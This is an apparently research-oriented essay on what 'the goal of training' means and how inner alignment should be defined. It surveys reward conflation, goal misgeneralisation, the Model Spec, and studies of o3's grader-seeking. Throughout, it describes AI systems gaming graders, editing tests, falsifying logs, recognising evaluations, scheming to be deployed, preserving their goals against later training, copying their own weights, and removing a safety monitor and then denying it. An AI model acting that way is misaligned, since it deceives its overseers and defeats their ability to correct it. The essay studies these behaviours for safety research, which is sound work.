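### Parts that no engineer understands

Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. A watchmaker puts a spring in a watch to drive the hands, and knows roughly how the spring does it. But if a neural network has a capital-tracking part, that part emerged during training, and the engineers may never find out about it.

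The 2026 paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The paper concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted. In the same way, an engineer's intention for a whole network could give functions to parts that the engineer knows nothing about.

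The example shows that a part can have a function even if its builder doesn't understand it, but the rule may be too broad. Suppose a piece of grit lodges in a leaking pipe and seals the hole by chance. The grit helps the pipe carry water, but most people would not say that sealing the hole is its function. We could exclude the grit by requiring that a part be there because of what it does, but then a part's function would depend on its history again, which deployment functions were meant to avoid.

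This matters for inner alignment because a mesa-objective would depend on some component of the network. Suppose an agent has a component that ranks routes by whether they end at something red, and a company uses the agent in a building where all the doors are red. The component helps the agent find doors by picking out red things, so that is the component's deployment function. The company wants the agent to find doors, but that purpose need not appear anywhere inside the agent.

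In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues call what designers and users want from a robot a purpose, and the robot's internal representation of it a desire. Designers can build in a desire, such as keeping the battery charged, or the robot can learn one, such as sorting fruit into different containers. Sorting might mean putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one home, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. A desire is aligned with a purpose if both correspond to the same outcome in each setting.

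This gives a fairly clear sense in which a machine can share a person's goal. The learning algorithm does not need a goal of its own, although something still has to give the robot the person's goal.

### A reward that pays for the means

Designers usually have to express what they want through data or rewards. Marklund and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong when a reward function mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer their taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

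They represent what people want for its own sake by a reward r for each state. The value V* of a state measures how much reward to expect from there onwards, compared with the long-run average, if the agent acts in the best possible way. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, after we rescale it and add a constant where necessary,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*,

where β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1.

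Their main example has three states with rewards of 0, −1 and a large number M. We can picture them as an ordinary day, a day spent queueing for tickets, and a concert. Each time the agent tries to leave the ordinary state, it succeeds with a small probability ε. From the queue, it can go on to the concert or stay. After the concert, it returns to the ordinary state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that goes to every concert waits 100 days on average, queues for one day and spends one day at the concert. It therefore earns 99 every 102 days, or about 0.97 a day. An agent that stays in the queue forever earns −1 a day, which is the worst possible result.

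The queue has a high value even though nobody enjoys it, because being there saves an average wait of 100 days. At 0.97 a day, this makes it worth about 97 more than the ordinary state. Now suppose the proxy is 95% reward and 5% value:

| State | Reward r | Value, relative to an ordinary day | Proxy with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queue | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Concert | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

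The concert still scores far higher than the queue on the proxy. But going to every concert now earns an average of only 1.02 a day, while staying in the queue earns 3.9, so an agent that maximises the proxy will never leave the queue. With these numbers, a β of just over 0.02 is enough.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, in the three-state example, if β is always at least some fixed positive amount, however small, then maximising the proxy gives the worst possible average reward whenever M is large enough and ε is small enough. This happens because the agent can rarely return to the state people want, but can stay indefinitely in one that only leads to it.

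A common way of learning rewards from people can produce this mixture. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. But they may also prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward is V* plus a constant if people judge in this way, each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data is unlimited. In the concert example, maximising this learned reward would keep the agent in the queue even if a concert were worth only 1.02.

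Potential-based bonuses avoid this problem because they depend only on changes in value, whereas the agent receives a reward equal to value again for every moment it spends in a promising position.

Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, and the learned reward was high as it climbed. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. If its reward is high when a patient resists for a minute, it might keep arranging one-minute successes, since a cured patient would stop coming. They acknowledge that their exact definition of conflation probably won't hold in real settings, and their theorem covers only the three-state example.

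The agent on the ladder scored well on the reward function that trained it. If that function was the goal of training, nothing had gone wrong with the agent's goal. It failed by the standard of the people who wanted it to finish the level. Marklund and colleagues can state this difference precisely, because their example contains both r and r̂. Real developers have only the proxy and whatever they can say about what they meant.

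### Intentions in writing

OpenAI has published such a statement, the Model Spec, since 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behaviour the company wants but not the training recipe. It is meant mainly for people, who can use it to debate what the models should do. It is therefore a good example of an intended goal that exists separately from any loss or reward function.

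In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

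Much of the intention in the Spec is to defer to other people's intentions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already ranked instructions by authority and let developers and users override many defaults. For example, a user who asked for a realistic pirate overrode the guideline against swearing. The 2026 version also discusses how far a model should go beyond a user's words. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) allows a model to point out that somebody might regret sending an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what the person will decide as a decision already made.

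The goal designers have in training a model can also differ from the goal they want the model to have. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that benefiting humanity was its own goal, and that it wanted its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. Similarly, a football league may hire referees because it wants exciting matches, but it does not want the referees to make decisions for the sake of excitement.

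The Spec can settle many questions about intended behaviour, but it does not fully fix a goal for training. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not yet match the document:

- Training may lag behind the latest version.
- Training may accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.
- No training process can cover every case.
- A model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere.

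All four treat the Spec as a standard that the models fall short of. But OpenAI usually writes the Spec to be no more than three months ahead of current behaviour, and when training produces a conflict with it, the company may change either the model or the Spec. To the extent that OpenAI changes the Spec to fit the models, the Spec describes what training produced and is less useful as a record of what training was meant to produce.

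The Spec's examples can also leave its principles open to interpretation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same response. Such examples don't show what OpenAI wants when those considerations conflict, just as a maze in which every door is red doesn't show whether the goal is to reach a door or something red.

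### Designers who disagree or haven't decided

A model may have many designers, which makes it harder to appeal to their intentions. Dozens of people at OpenAI have written parts of the Spec, and many more have commented on it. The company reports that contributors can often agree if they describe the trade-offs precisely enough. A group with a procedure for approving a text can have an intention in roughly the way a parliament can.

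But many intentions never go through such a procedure. Suppose one programmer of the red-door maze wants an agent that finds doors, and another wants one that finds the way out. Every door in training leads outside, so they never notice that they disagree. If the trained agent later walks into a cupboard, it has done what the first programmer wanted but not what the second wanted. There may be no fact about what "the designers" intended beyond what each programmer wanted.

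People also change their minds. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version removed separate sections that had asked models to love humanity and be curious. It also moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level, where nobody outside OpenAI can override it, to the user level, where users can. For a model whose training ended the month before, the revision doesn't affect whether it is aligned with what its designers wanted at the time, but it could make the model more or less aligned with what they want now, even though the model hasn't changed. Both are coherent standards for alignment, but people who talk about the goal of training rarely say which they mean.

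Designers may have no view about blue doors. Unlike a list of old scores, they can answer a question about a new case, but their answer may express a decision they have just made rather than what they had wanted all along. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which cannot cover every case in advance and needs later rulings to clarify it. A ruling can settle how a model should behave from now on, but it is harder to see how it could settle what last year's training was aiming at.

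Users add a different complication, because a deployment function is defined partly by use. If a fraudster uses a customer-service model to write scam messages, writing them becomes one of its functions. When the model refuses, it malfunctions relative to that function, even if its designers wanted it to refuse. We could avoid this by giving designers priority over users, as we do when we say a screwdriver is for screws even though people open paint tins with it. The fraudster's intention should not count towards the goal of training in any case, because it came after training had finished.

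### How an intention reaches the model

The formula for a gradient step has no term for the programmers' intentions. Two teams that run the same code on the same mazes with the same random numbers will get identical networks, even if one team wants an agent that finds doors and the other wants one that finds red things. Programmers' intentions can affect the network only through what they do, such as choosing the data, writing the rewards, and deciding when to stop training or which version to release.

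This is a good reason not to predict a model's goal from its designers' wishes, but it does not show that the model has no purpose. A potter's intention also affects the clay only through the potter's hands, and we still say the pot is for holding water. The main difference is that the potter can see a crooked side and straighten it, while developers may not be able to see which goal a network has learned.

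Intentions can therefore explain why people trained a model and used particular data, while the data and the updates explain how the parameters changed. When the designers make a mistake, these explanations lead to different predictions. For example, someone who knows only what the team wanted will expect an agent that finishes *Montezuma's Revenge*, but after inspecting the learned reward they might expect it to stay on the ladder.

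### What makes a reward function wrong

The best argument that the purpose comes from the designers' intention is that we need their intention to call a reward function mistaken. If the "reached_door" function in the maze code checks for red pixels, it has a bug, because the programmers meant it to check for doors. If the goal of training were whatever the code rewards, this would not be a bug. Selection and selected functions cannot explain the mistake either, because both would count reaching red things as a success.

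When designers correct a reward, they usually think they are stating the old goal properly rather than giving training a new one. The learned reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* likewise expressed poorly what its designers wanted.

A written intention makes such judgements easier for other people. OpenAI says a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". For example, Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. We can call the denial a failure by the Spec's standard of honesty without knowing which rewards led to it.

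The programmers' intentions can provide a standard for judging a reward function even when those intentions are vague about some cases. The programmers may have no opinion about blue doors and still be certain they did not want an agent that keeps bumping into a red wall. Many errors in reward functions are obvious once somebody notices them.

But the standard belongs to the people who run the training. A cook who wants a moist cake can say that the oven is too hot without implying that the oven wants one. If "the goal of training" means the designers' intention, the phrase works like "the goal of the experiment", which normally refers to what the scientists hope to find out. A model could share that goal by wanting what its designers wanted it to want, even if the algorithm that changed its parameters had no goal.

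## What do trained models turn out to pursue?

Engineers may know the loss function, the rewards and their own intentions, and still be unable to say what the finished model will pursue. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) expect a model to end up with patterns of thought that produce the behaviour that causes training to keep them. This would narrow the possibilities, but several very different motivations fit the description equally well, so we also need experiments to tell them apart.

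### A causal graph for a coding agent

In this model, a cognitive pattern is any computation inside an AI system that affects the system's actions. Its influence is large if removing it would change those actions a lot and in many situations. Training selects a pattern when it gains influence.

A model has a motivation if we can predict some of its behaviour by treating it as favouring actions it believes will lead to some result. The result can be as modest as a closing bracket after every opening one. This definition does not imply that the network has separate parts for beliefs and wishes.

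Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects for a model that learns to write code by reinforcement learning. The model's actions determine how many test cases its code passes and how highly a reward model scores it, and these add up to the reward. The reward determines how much influence the patterns behind the actions will have in deployment. That influence has further effects, perhaps on the number of paperclips in the distant future.

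To estimate how strongly training selects for pursuing X, we find X on the graph and ask whether a model that pursued X would raise its own reward. A model whose long-term goal is paperclips needs influence in deployment, so it will try to score well. Training will also favour a model that pursues a high number in the company's log of rewards, if the model can raise that number only by writing code that scores better. If it can instead edit the log without affecting the reward that training uses, it will do that and gain no influence.

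Suppose a task has ten test cases, one of which contains a mistake, so code passes it only by giving a wrong answer. The reward model awards up to five more points, the last of them for confident comments, whether or not they are justified.

| What the model wants | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does what the user needs | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| To pass every test | 10 | 4 | 14 |
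| To pass every test and please the reward model | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A high reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Paperclips in the long run | 10 | 5 | 15 |

### Three kinds of motivation with the same score

The last three rows correspond to the three kinds of motivation that Mallen and Shlegeris consider fittest. A kludge is a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model. A fitness-seeker pursues influence in deployment, or a close cause of it such as reward, for its own sake. A schemer wants something that influence in deployment would help it get, such as paperclips, and treats a high score as a means of getting it.

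Fitness-seekers can pursue different goals. Suppose developers credibly promise a model a high reward for doing something harmful, such as deleting a colleague's files. A model that pursues reward will delete them, even if it predicts that the developers will then try to remove this tendency before release, whereas a model that pursues influence in deployment will leave the files alone.

Schemers may be slightly less fit than the simple graph suggests. A schemer might see a better route to its goal than being deployed, such as copying its own parameters to another computer, and it could lose influence by trying. It might also mistake a trap set by its developers for a real opportunity. A schemer also doesn't need to have the same goal in every context. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, rarely schemed, but when it did, it was for animal welfare in some contexts and long-run harmlessness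 in others.

A model with a kludge of drives does badly in a training environment that none of them fits. If the model still knows what would score well there, training will strengthen whatever general motivation leads it to use that knowledge, which favours fitness-seeking or scheming. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one drive for each would be enough.

All three kinds of model behave alike in training, but Mallen and Shlegeris expect them to behave differently afterwards. Schemers will probably try to gain power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. Fitness-seekers seem fairly likely to keep doing whatever would be rewarded locally. A kludge's behavior will depend on its particular drives.

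Which of these models shares the goal of training depends on what that goal is. If the goal is the reward signal, the reward-seeker shares it. If the goal is to be selected, the model that wants influence in deployment shares it, although no part of the training procedure has that aim. The kludge in the table comes closest to sharing the reward function, at least on tasks like those in training, because it wants the two things that the function adds together. The schemer shares none of these goals, despite its perfect score. The model that wants what its designers wanted gets the lowest reward of the five.

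### Why the highest score may not win

Developers can try to close the gap between 13 and 15 by correcting the faulty test and improving the reward model. They can also change the instructions so that the model is told to do what the reward function rewards. Even if they do neither, the intended motivation might survive if a few minor drives guide the model's behavior when serving the user would reduce reward.

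Training might also change the model's beliefs instead of its motivation. The model could still want to do what users need but come to believe that users need the faulty test to pass. This model and one that simply wants to pass tests will both give the wrong answer in training. If the developers convincingly explain that they don't want that answer, only the model with the mistaken belief should stop giving it.

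The motivations a model ends up with also depend on how likely each one was at the start. Mallen and Shlegeris compare training to Bayesian reasoning, where the result depends on how probable each hypothesis was beforehand as well as on the evidence. Suppose a language model is initially ten times as likely to develop a motivation to follow instructions as a motivation to get reward, and training then favours the reward motivation by four to one. The model is still two and a half times as likely to end up motivated to follow instructions as to get reward.

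Many considerations affect these starting odds:

- Current models still owe much of their behaviour to the text they first learned to predict. Many probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the tricks that would have raised their reward.
- A single general motivation may take fewer parameters to represent than a collection of drives, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers.
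- There are far more long-term goals that would lead a model to scheme than there are ways of being a fitness-seeker.
- On the other hand, a schemer has to work out why a high score serves its goal, and training may favour a model that skips this step. A schemer that never does anything in training except earn reward might even lose its original goal.
- Developers may make the intended motivation prominent by writing it down.

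*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) treats the written goal and the developers' intentions as separate things a model might learn to pursue. The model is more likely to learn the written goal, because an automated grader may read the specification every time it scores an answer, while the intentions of several hundred employees affect training only indirectly. But the model may adopt a convenient interpretation of the specification. For example, if the specification requires honesty and the graders also reward finished tasks, training may favour a reading of "honest" that permits technically true but misleading statements.

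### Testing as a second round of selection

After reinforcement learning and before release, companies test a model, examine its reasoning, use it themselves and often go back to change the training. This testing is a second selection process, and it can favour different motivations from those that reinforcement learning favours. For example, offering reward for harmful behaviour would expose a model that pursues reward above all. Once developers run this test, such a model is no longer one of those that selection favours most.

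Testing models before release should favour the intended motivation, but it might also favour one that developers would like much less. Schemers and models that want influence in deployment have a reason to behave well in tests, because failing would keep them from being released. Developers who keep adjusting the training until a model passes may also teach it to recognise tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

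The model leaves out some processes that may matter more than anything on the graph. An AI system that reflects on its own motivations may change them. Systems that share memories could pass ideas to one another, and the ideas that spread best might not be the ones that training rewarded. Culture and natural selection have both strongly shaped human motivation, so we might expect something similar in AI systems that remember and communicate over long periods.

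The order of events in training could also decide the outcome. If graders catch a clumsy trick a few times early on, the model may never try a subtler version that the graders would have missed. The graph cannot represent this because it shows only one typical episode.

### Coins, gems and keys

The behavioural selection model predicts that different goals can fit the same training. Experiments with much simpler agents had already shown this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but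 it usually ignored the coin and went to the end.

An agent whose goal was to reach the wall would have done the same, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right, straight through it, every time. But the critic, the part of the system that predicts reward, gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic didn't track the coin either. Across 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions.

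Counting coins can make such an agent look better than it is. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of each level still got 59.13% of randomly placed coins. But a baseline agent got 55.50%, and the small difference might only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. More variation was needed in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner and then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location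 no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

In CoinRun, the reward function, the reward signal and the designers' intention all favored reaching the coin. An agent that runs past the coin therefore shares none of them. If another agent did go to the coin, we could not tell from the experiment which of the three it had learned.

A second maze experiment does separate the reward function from the intention. The agent was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems, a condition they need because neither object is a yellow line. As with the blue door, the training scores don't distinguish between the two choices, and the reward code may not either, so whether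 this counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on what the designers intended.

In another experiment, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it received a reward for each chest. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth a reward. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. The agent had learned to collect keys as a means of getting reward, and it kept collecting them even when extra keys earned nothing.

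"Goal" here means a pattern in behaviour. Langosco and colleagues use an agent's route to estimate the probability that it was pursuing some objective rather than following a fixed set of moves. In a simple grid, they moved the goal and considered an agent that went efficiently to the goal's old position. They put the probability that this agent was pursuing an objective at 0.9999. For an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. They note that their experiments do not show whether the agents search among options internally, as a mesa-optimizer would.

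### Changing the reward itself

In CoinRun, an agent can get the reward only by reaching the coin, so we cannot learn from it whether an agent would prefer the reward signal to the task. Anthropic tested this more directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by gradually leading a Claude model towards an opportunity to modify its own reward function. Turner counts 8 modifications in about 33,000 trials, or roughly one in 4,000. Even if this count were several times too low, the rate would be well under 1%.

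This is good evidence that the model did not pursue the highest possible number by every available means. It is weaker evidence about whether the model pursued reward in a milder way. A model can choose every answer to raise its score without touching the code that computes the score. It might also leave the code alone because it rarely generates the idea of changing it, or because earlier training taught it not to tamper. So the experiment separates the reward signal from the task only where getting the signal requires an unusual and rather drastic action.

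### The same answers under different instructions

Models game specifications much more often than they rewrite reward functions. What a model learns from gaming a specification seems to depend partly on the instructions it was given at the time.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Inoculation Prompting* using supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. One experiment used programming problems that each showed the model one test case. The example solutions cheated by returning the expected answer for that test, and would usually fail on other inputs. One version of the training gave only the problem and the cheating solution. The other added an instruction asking for code that would pass only the test provided.

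The model trained with the added instruction cheated less when it later received ordinary problems. With two of the four instructions the researchers tried, it also solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat. It could still learn programming syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and use was not enough by itself.

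The method also worked on other unwanted habits. In one case, every restaurant review in the training data that mentioned the ambience had a high rating, and every other review had a low one. A model trained on these reviews did badly when the researchers reversed the pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned the ambience largely prevented this.

One possible explanation is that a model told to cheat has less to learn from examples of cheating. Suppose a model gives the cheating answer a probability of 0.05 under a normal prompt and 0.8 when it is asked to cheat. The loss is 3.00 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, so the update that makes cheating more likely is smaller. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually made better inoculations, with correlations between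 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. But in the experiment with the largest improvement in coding, none of the instructions had made the untrained model cheat. The method can also be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

These results make it harder to infer a model's goal from the answers that training rewarded. The models behaved differently even though the target answers and the loss formula were the same. The experiments show that the same answer can count as obedience under one instruction and as cheating under another, and that models are sensitive to the difference. They do not show that identical training can lead to different goals, because the instructions differed and were part of the training data.

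In a November 2025 study of the same issue in reinforcement learning, Anthropic found that training a model on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training, and that inoculation prompts reduced the effect. Mallen and Shlegeris describe one of Anthropic's models as caring about reward hacking when it writes code but behaving well in ordinary chat. That would make the model a kludge whose drives depend on context.

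Inoculation may also hide a bad behaviour without removing it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the training instruction as a trigger, because putting it back into the prompt can make the behaviour return. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a close paraphrase of the instruction can have the same effect. In such cases the model seems to have learned when to misbehave, and a test with ordinary prompts would miss the behaviour.

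### Reasoning about the grader

Language models know a lot about how developers train AI systems, so unlike the CoinRun agent, they can think about what the training process rewards. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its o3 model did this more and more during one stretch of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers use the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario it was given.

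In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also searched its files for a grading program more often. It used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be judging it. In one task that gave the model a reason to falsify a log, this kind of reasoning became more common even though the total amount of reasoning stayed roughly the same.

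Later training reduced metagaming on the log task from 54.9% of answers to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released the model, and reduced misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing its reasons down. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

It is hard to infer a model's goal from such reasoning. Turner warned that a model's mention of reward has at least four explanations, only one of which is that the model wants reward for its own sake. OpenAI's researchers likewise could not tell why a model took a misaligned action just by reading what it wrote beforehand. A model's unwritten thoughts about a grader can also influence its behaviour. Researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and when they suppressed it, the model's behaviour changed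 and its reward in training fell.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change what a model believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to checkpoints of o3, copies of the model that OpenAI saved at different points in training.

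Telling the model in a prompt what its grader likes does not work well, because a capable model may realise it is being tested. The researchers therefore trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences as fact. They avoided documents that showed AI models acting on these preferences, since the model might have copied that behaviour.

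A model that learns that its grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code may assume that users prefer them too, and use them to be helpful rather than to satisfy the grader. So the documents always described two authorities with opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. Comparing the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference influences the model more.

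To check the method, the researchers built three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the model they had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. (The model it was built from had leaned that way to begin with.)

They then tested four o3 checkpoints on 14 sets of coding tasks. Over the course of reinforcement learning, the model gave more weight to the grader's preferences relative to the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership, and relative to an invented European law. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

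The most striking result concerns honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could complete its coding task only by using the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

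| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues usually measure such gaps in log-odds, where a rate p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), because a plain difference shrinks when both rates are close to 0% or 100%. By this measure, the gap grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to about 4.2 at the late one. The gap on the log task was also large at the late checkpoint.

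Unlike CoinRun, these experiments separate the grader's approval from the designers' intention, and the late checkpoint mostly followed the grader. The results also count against the idea that the checkpoint just wanted to finish its tasks. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task undone, even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

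Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters, on coding tasks until it learned to pass them by editing the tests. On a simple choice of coding style, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model by 86. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model seems to have learned something more general than how to edit them. In Kimi K2.5, another company's model, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

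The method does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid being changed, so a reward-seeker and a schemer could get the same result. It also does not distinguish wanting the reward signal from wanting to do whatever the grader would approve. A model that changes its quotation marks to please a grader is not interfering with the reward signal, so it would not meet Turner's criteria for a reward optimizer. The evidence about o3 also comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints without safety training. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not how sensitive the models people use are.

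### Acting with later training in mind

A schemer, or a model that wants influence in deployment, has a reason to consider how training will change it as well as its current score. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes consider the effect on later checkpoints, and sometimes describe those checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

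Behaviour like this would distinguish caring about the current reward from caring about how training changes the model. The second has the structure of scheming, because the model behaves as it does in training in order to preserve a goal. That goal could be good or bad, and might even be the one its developers intended.

Suppose a model believes that one answer is right but that its graders expect another. It writes that giving the expected answer will stop training from removing its honesty, and then gives that answer.

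If the model is acting on this thought, it is giving up honesty once to stay honest later. But it may instead want a good score, or be deferring to what the graders expect, and the written reasoning fits these explanations too. Researchers could test this by changing what the model believes about the effects of training, as Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about the grader. If the model gave the expected answer only when it thought its honesty was at risk, that would be evidence that it was protecting its honesty and not just pursuing its score.

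## How should inner alignment be defined?

By the end of its reinforcement learning, o3 usually did what it believed its grader rewarded, even after learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted something else. It more or less shared the goal of training if that goal was a high grade, but not if it was whatever the developers wanted. The 2019 definition of inner alignment compares a model's own objective with the base objective, so it can't be applied to o3 until someone specifies which of these goals is the base objective. Researchers have since proposed several other definitions, some of which make the comparison more precise while others drop it.

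### Hubinger's 2020 definitions

Hubinger published a new set of definitions in 2020, after seeing a lot of confusion about the old ones:

- An agent is impact aligned if it does nothing that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.
- It is intent aligned if the best possible policy for its behavioural objective would be impact aligned. Such an agent may still do harm by mistake.
- It is capability robust if it pursues its behavioural objective well even in new situations.
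- It is objective robust if the best policy for its behavioural objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective.
- A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if the best policy for its mesa-objective would do nothing bad by that same standard.
- An objective function is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned.

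Inner alignment implies objective robustness. A model that is also outer aligned is intent aligned, and if it is capability robust as well, it is impact aligned. The converses need not hold, so a model that doesn't search among options can be objective robust without being inner aligned. The two objectives also don't have to be identical. In a world where every door was red and nothing else was, an agent that sought red things would do nothing wrong by the standard of "reach a door".

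The base objective here is the loss or reward function, extended to every situation the model might meet. The definition tries to extend it by assuming "infinite data", and a commenter asked where the data would come from. Hubinger answered that the model only had to give the best possible output for every input it ever received, including after training. But a lookup table could do that for any finite list of inputs, and it doesn't seem intent aligned. Hubinger also granted that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment then starts to break down as a concept. Kokotajlo made a similar point about GPT-3.

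Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who both worked on the CoinRun experiments, pointed out a problem with the behavioural objective too. Suppose an agent keeps walking into a wall. If we infer its objective by assuming that it never makes mistakes, we must conclude that it wants to walk into walls and does so competently. Every agent would then count as capability robust. If we allow for mistakes, we need some way to tell a mistake from an odd preference, and the definitions don't provide one.

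Harris treated the human designer as the base optimizer and placed gradient descent one level down. Hubinger saw little use in this picture because gradient descent is not an agent in any meaningful sense and is not really "trying" to do anything. So these definitions don't require training to have an aim, only a standard for scoring models that also covers cases training never scored.

### Dropping the inner objective

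Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, prefers to define the terms by behaviour. Outer alignment is then about whether the model does what we want on the training distribution, and inner alignment is about whether it avoids catastrophic behaviour everywhere else. Applying this definition requires someone to judge what counts as acceptable behaviour, rather than work out how the reward function would have scored a blue door. The definition therefore depends on what people want, and it doesn't matter whether training has a goal.

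This approach also covers models with no objective inside them. For example, a program might solve small mazes by copying itself into every free space until one of the copies happens to be at the exit. In a much larger maze, it runs out of copies before reaching the exit, and its behavior looks aimed only at multiplying. The program follows one fixed rule and never compares options, so it has no mesa-objective. The 2019 definition therefore doesn't apply to it, but it can be inner misaligned under Shah's definition.

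Defining inner alignment this way blurs the line between an agent that gets lost in a new maze and one that walks skilfully to the wrong object. Koch and Langosco treat these as two ends of a spectrum, but they think the difference matters because a capable agent could do far more damage than a helpless one, which can only cause accidents.

Failures that happen during training are also hard to classify. One reader imagined a superintelligence that received good feedback and never met an unfamiliar situation, but caused a catastrophe during training anyway. This seems to be neither bad feedback nor bad generalisation. Shah proposed counting everything before the system began to carry out its plan as training, and everything after as a test. The failure would then count as bad generalisation, but Shah agreed that the name would be misleading if the later inputs were the same as the earlier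 ones.

### Does the objective include the training data?

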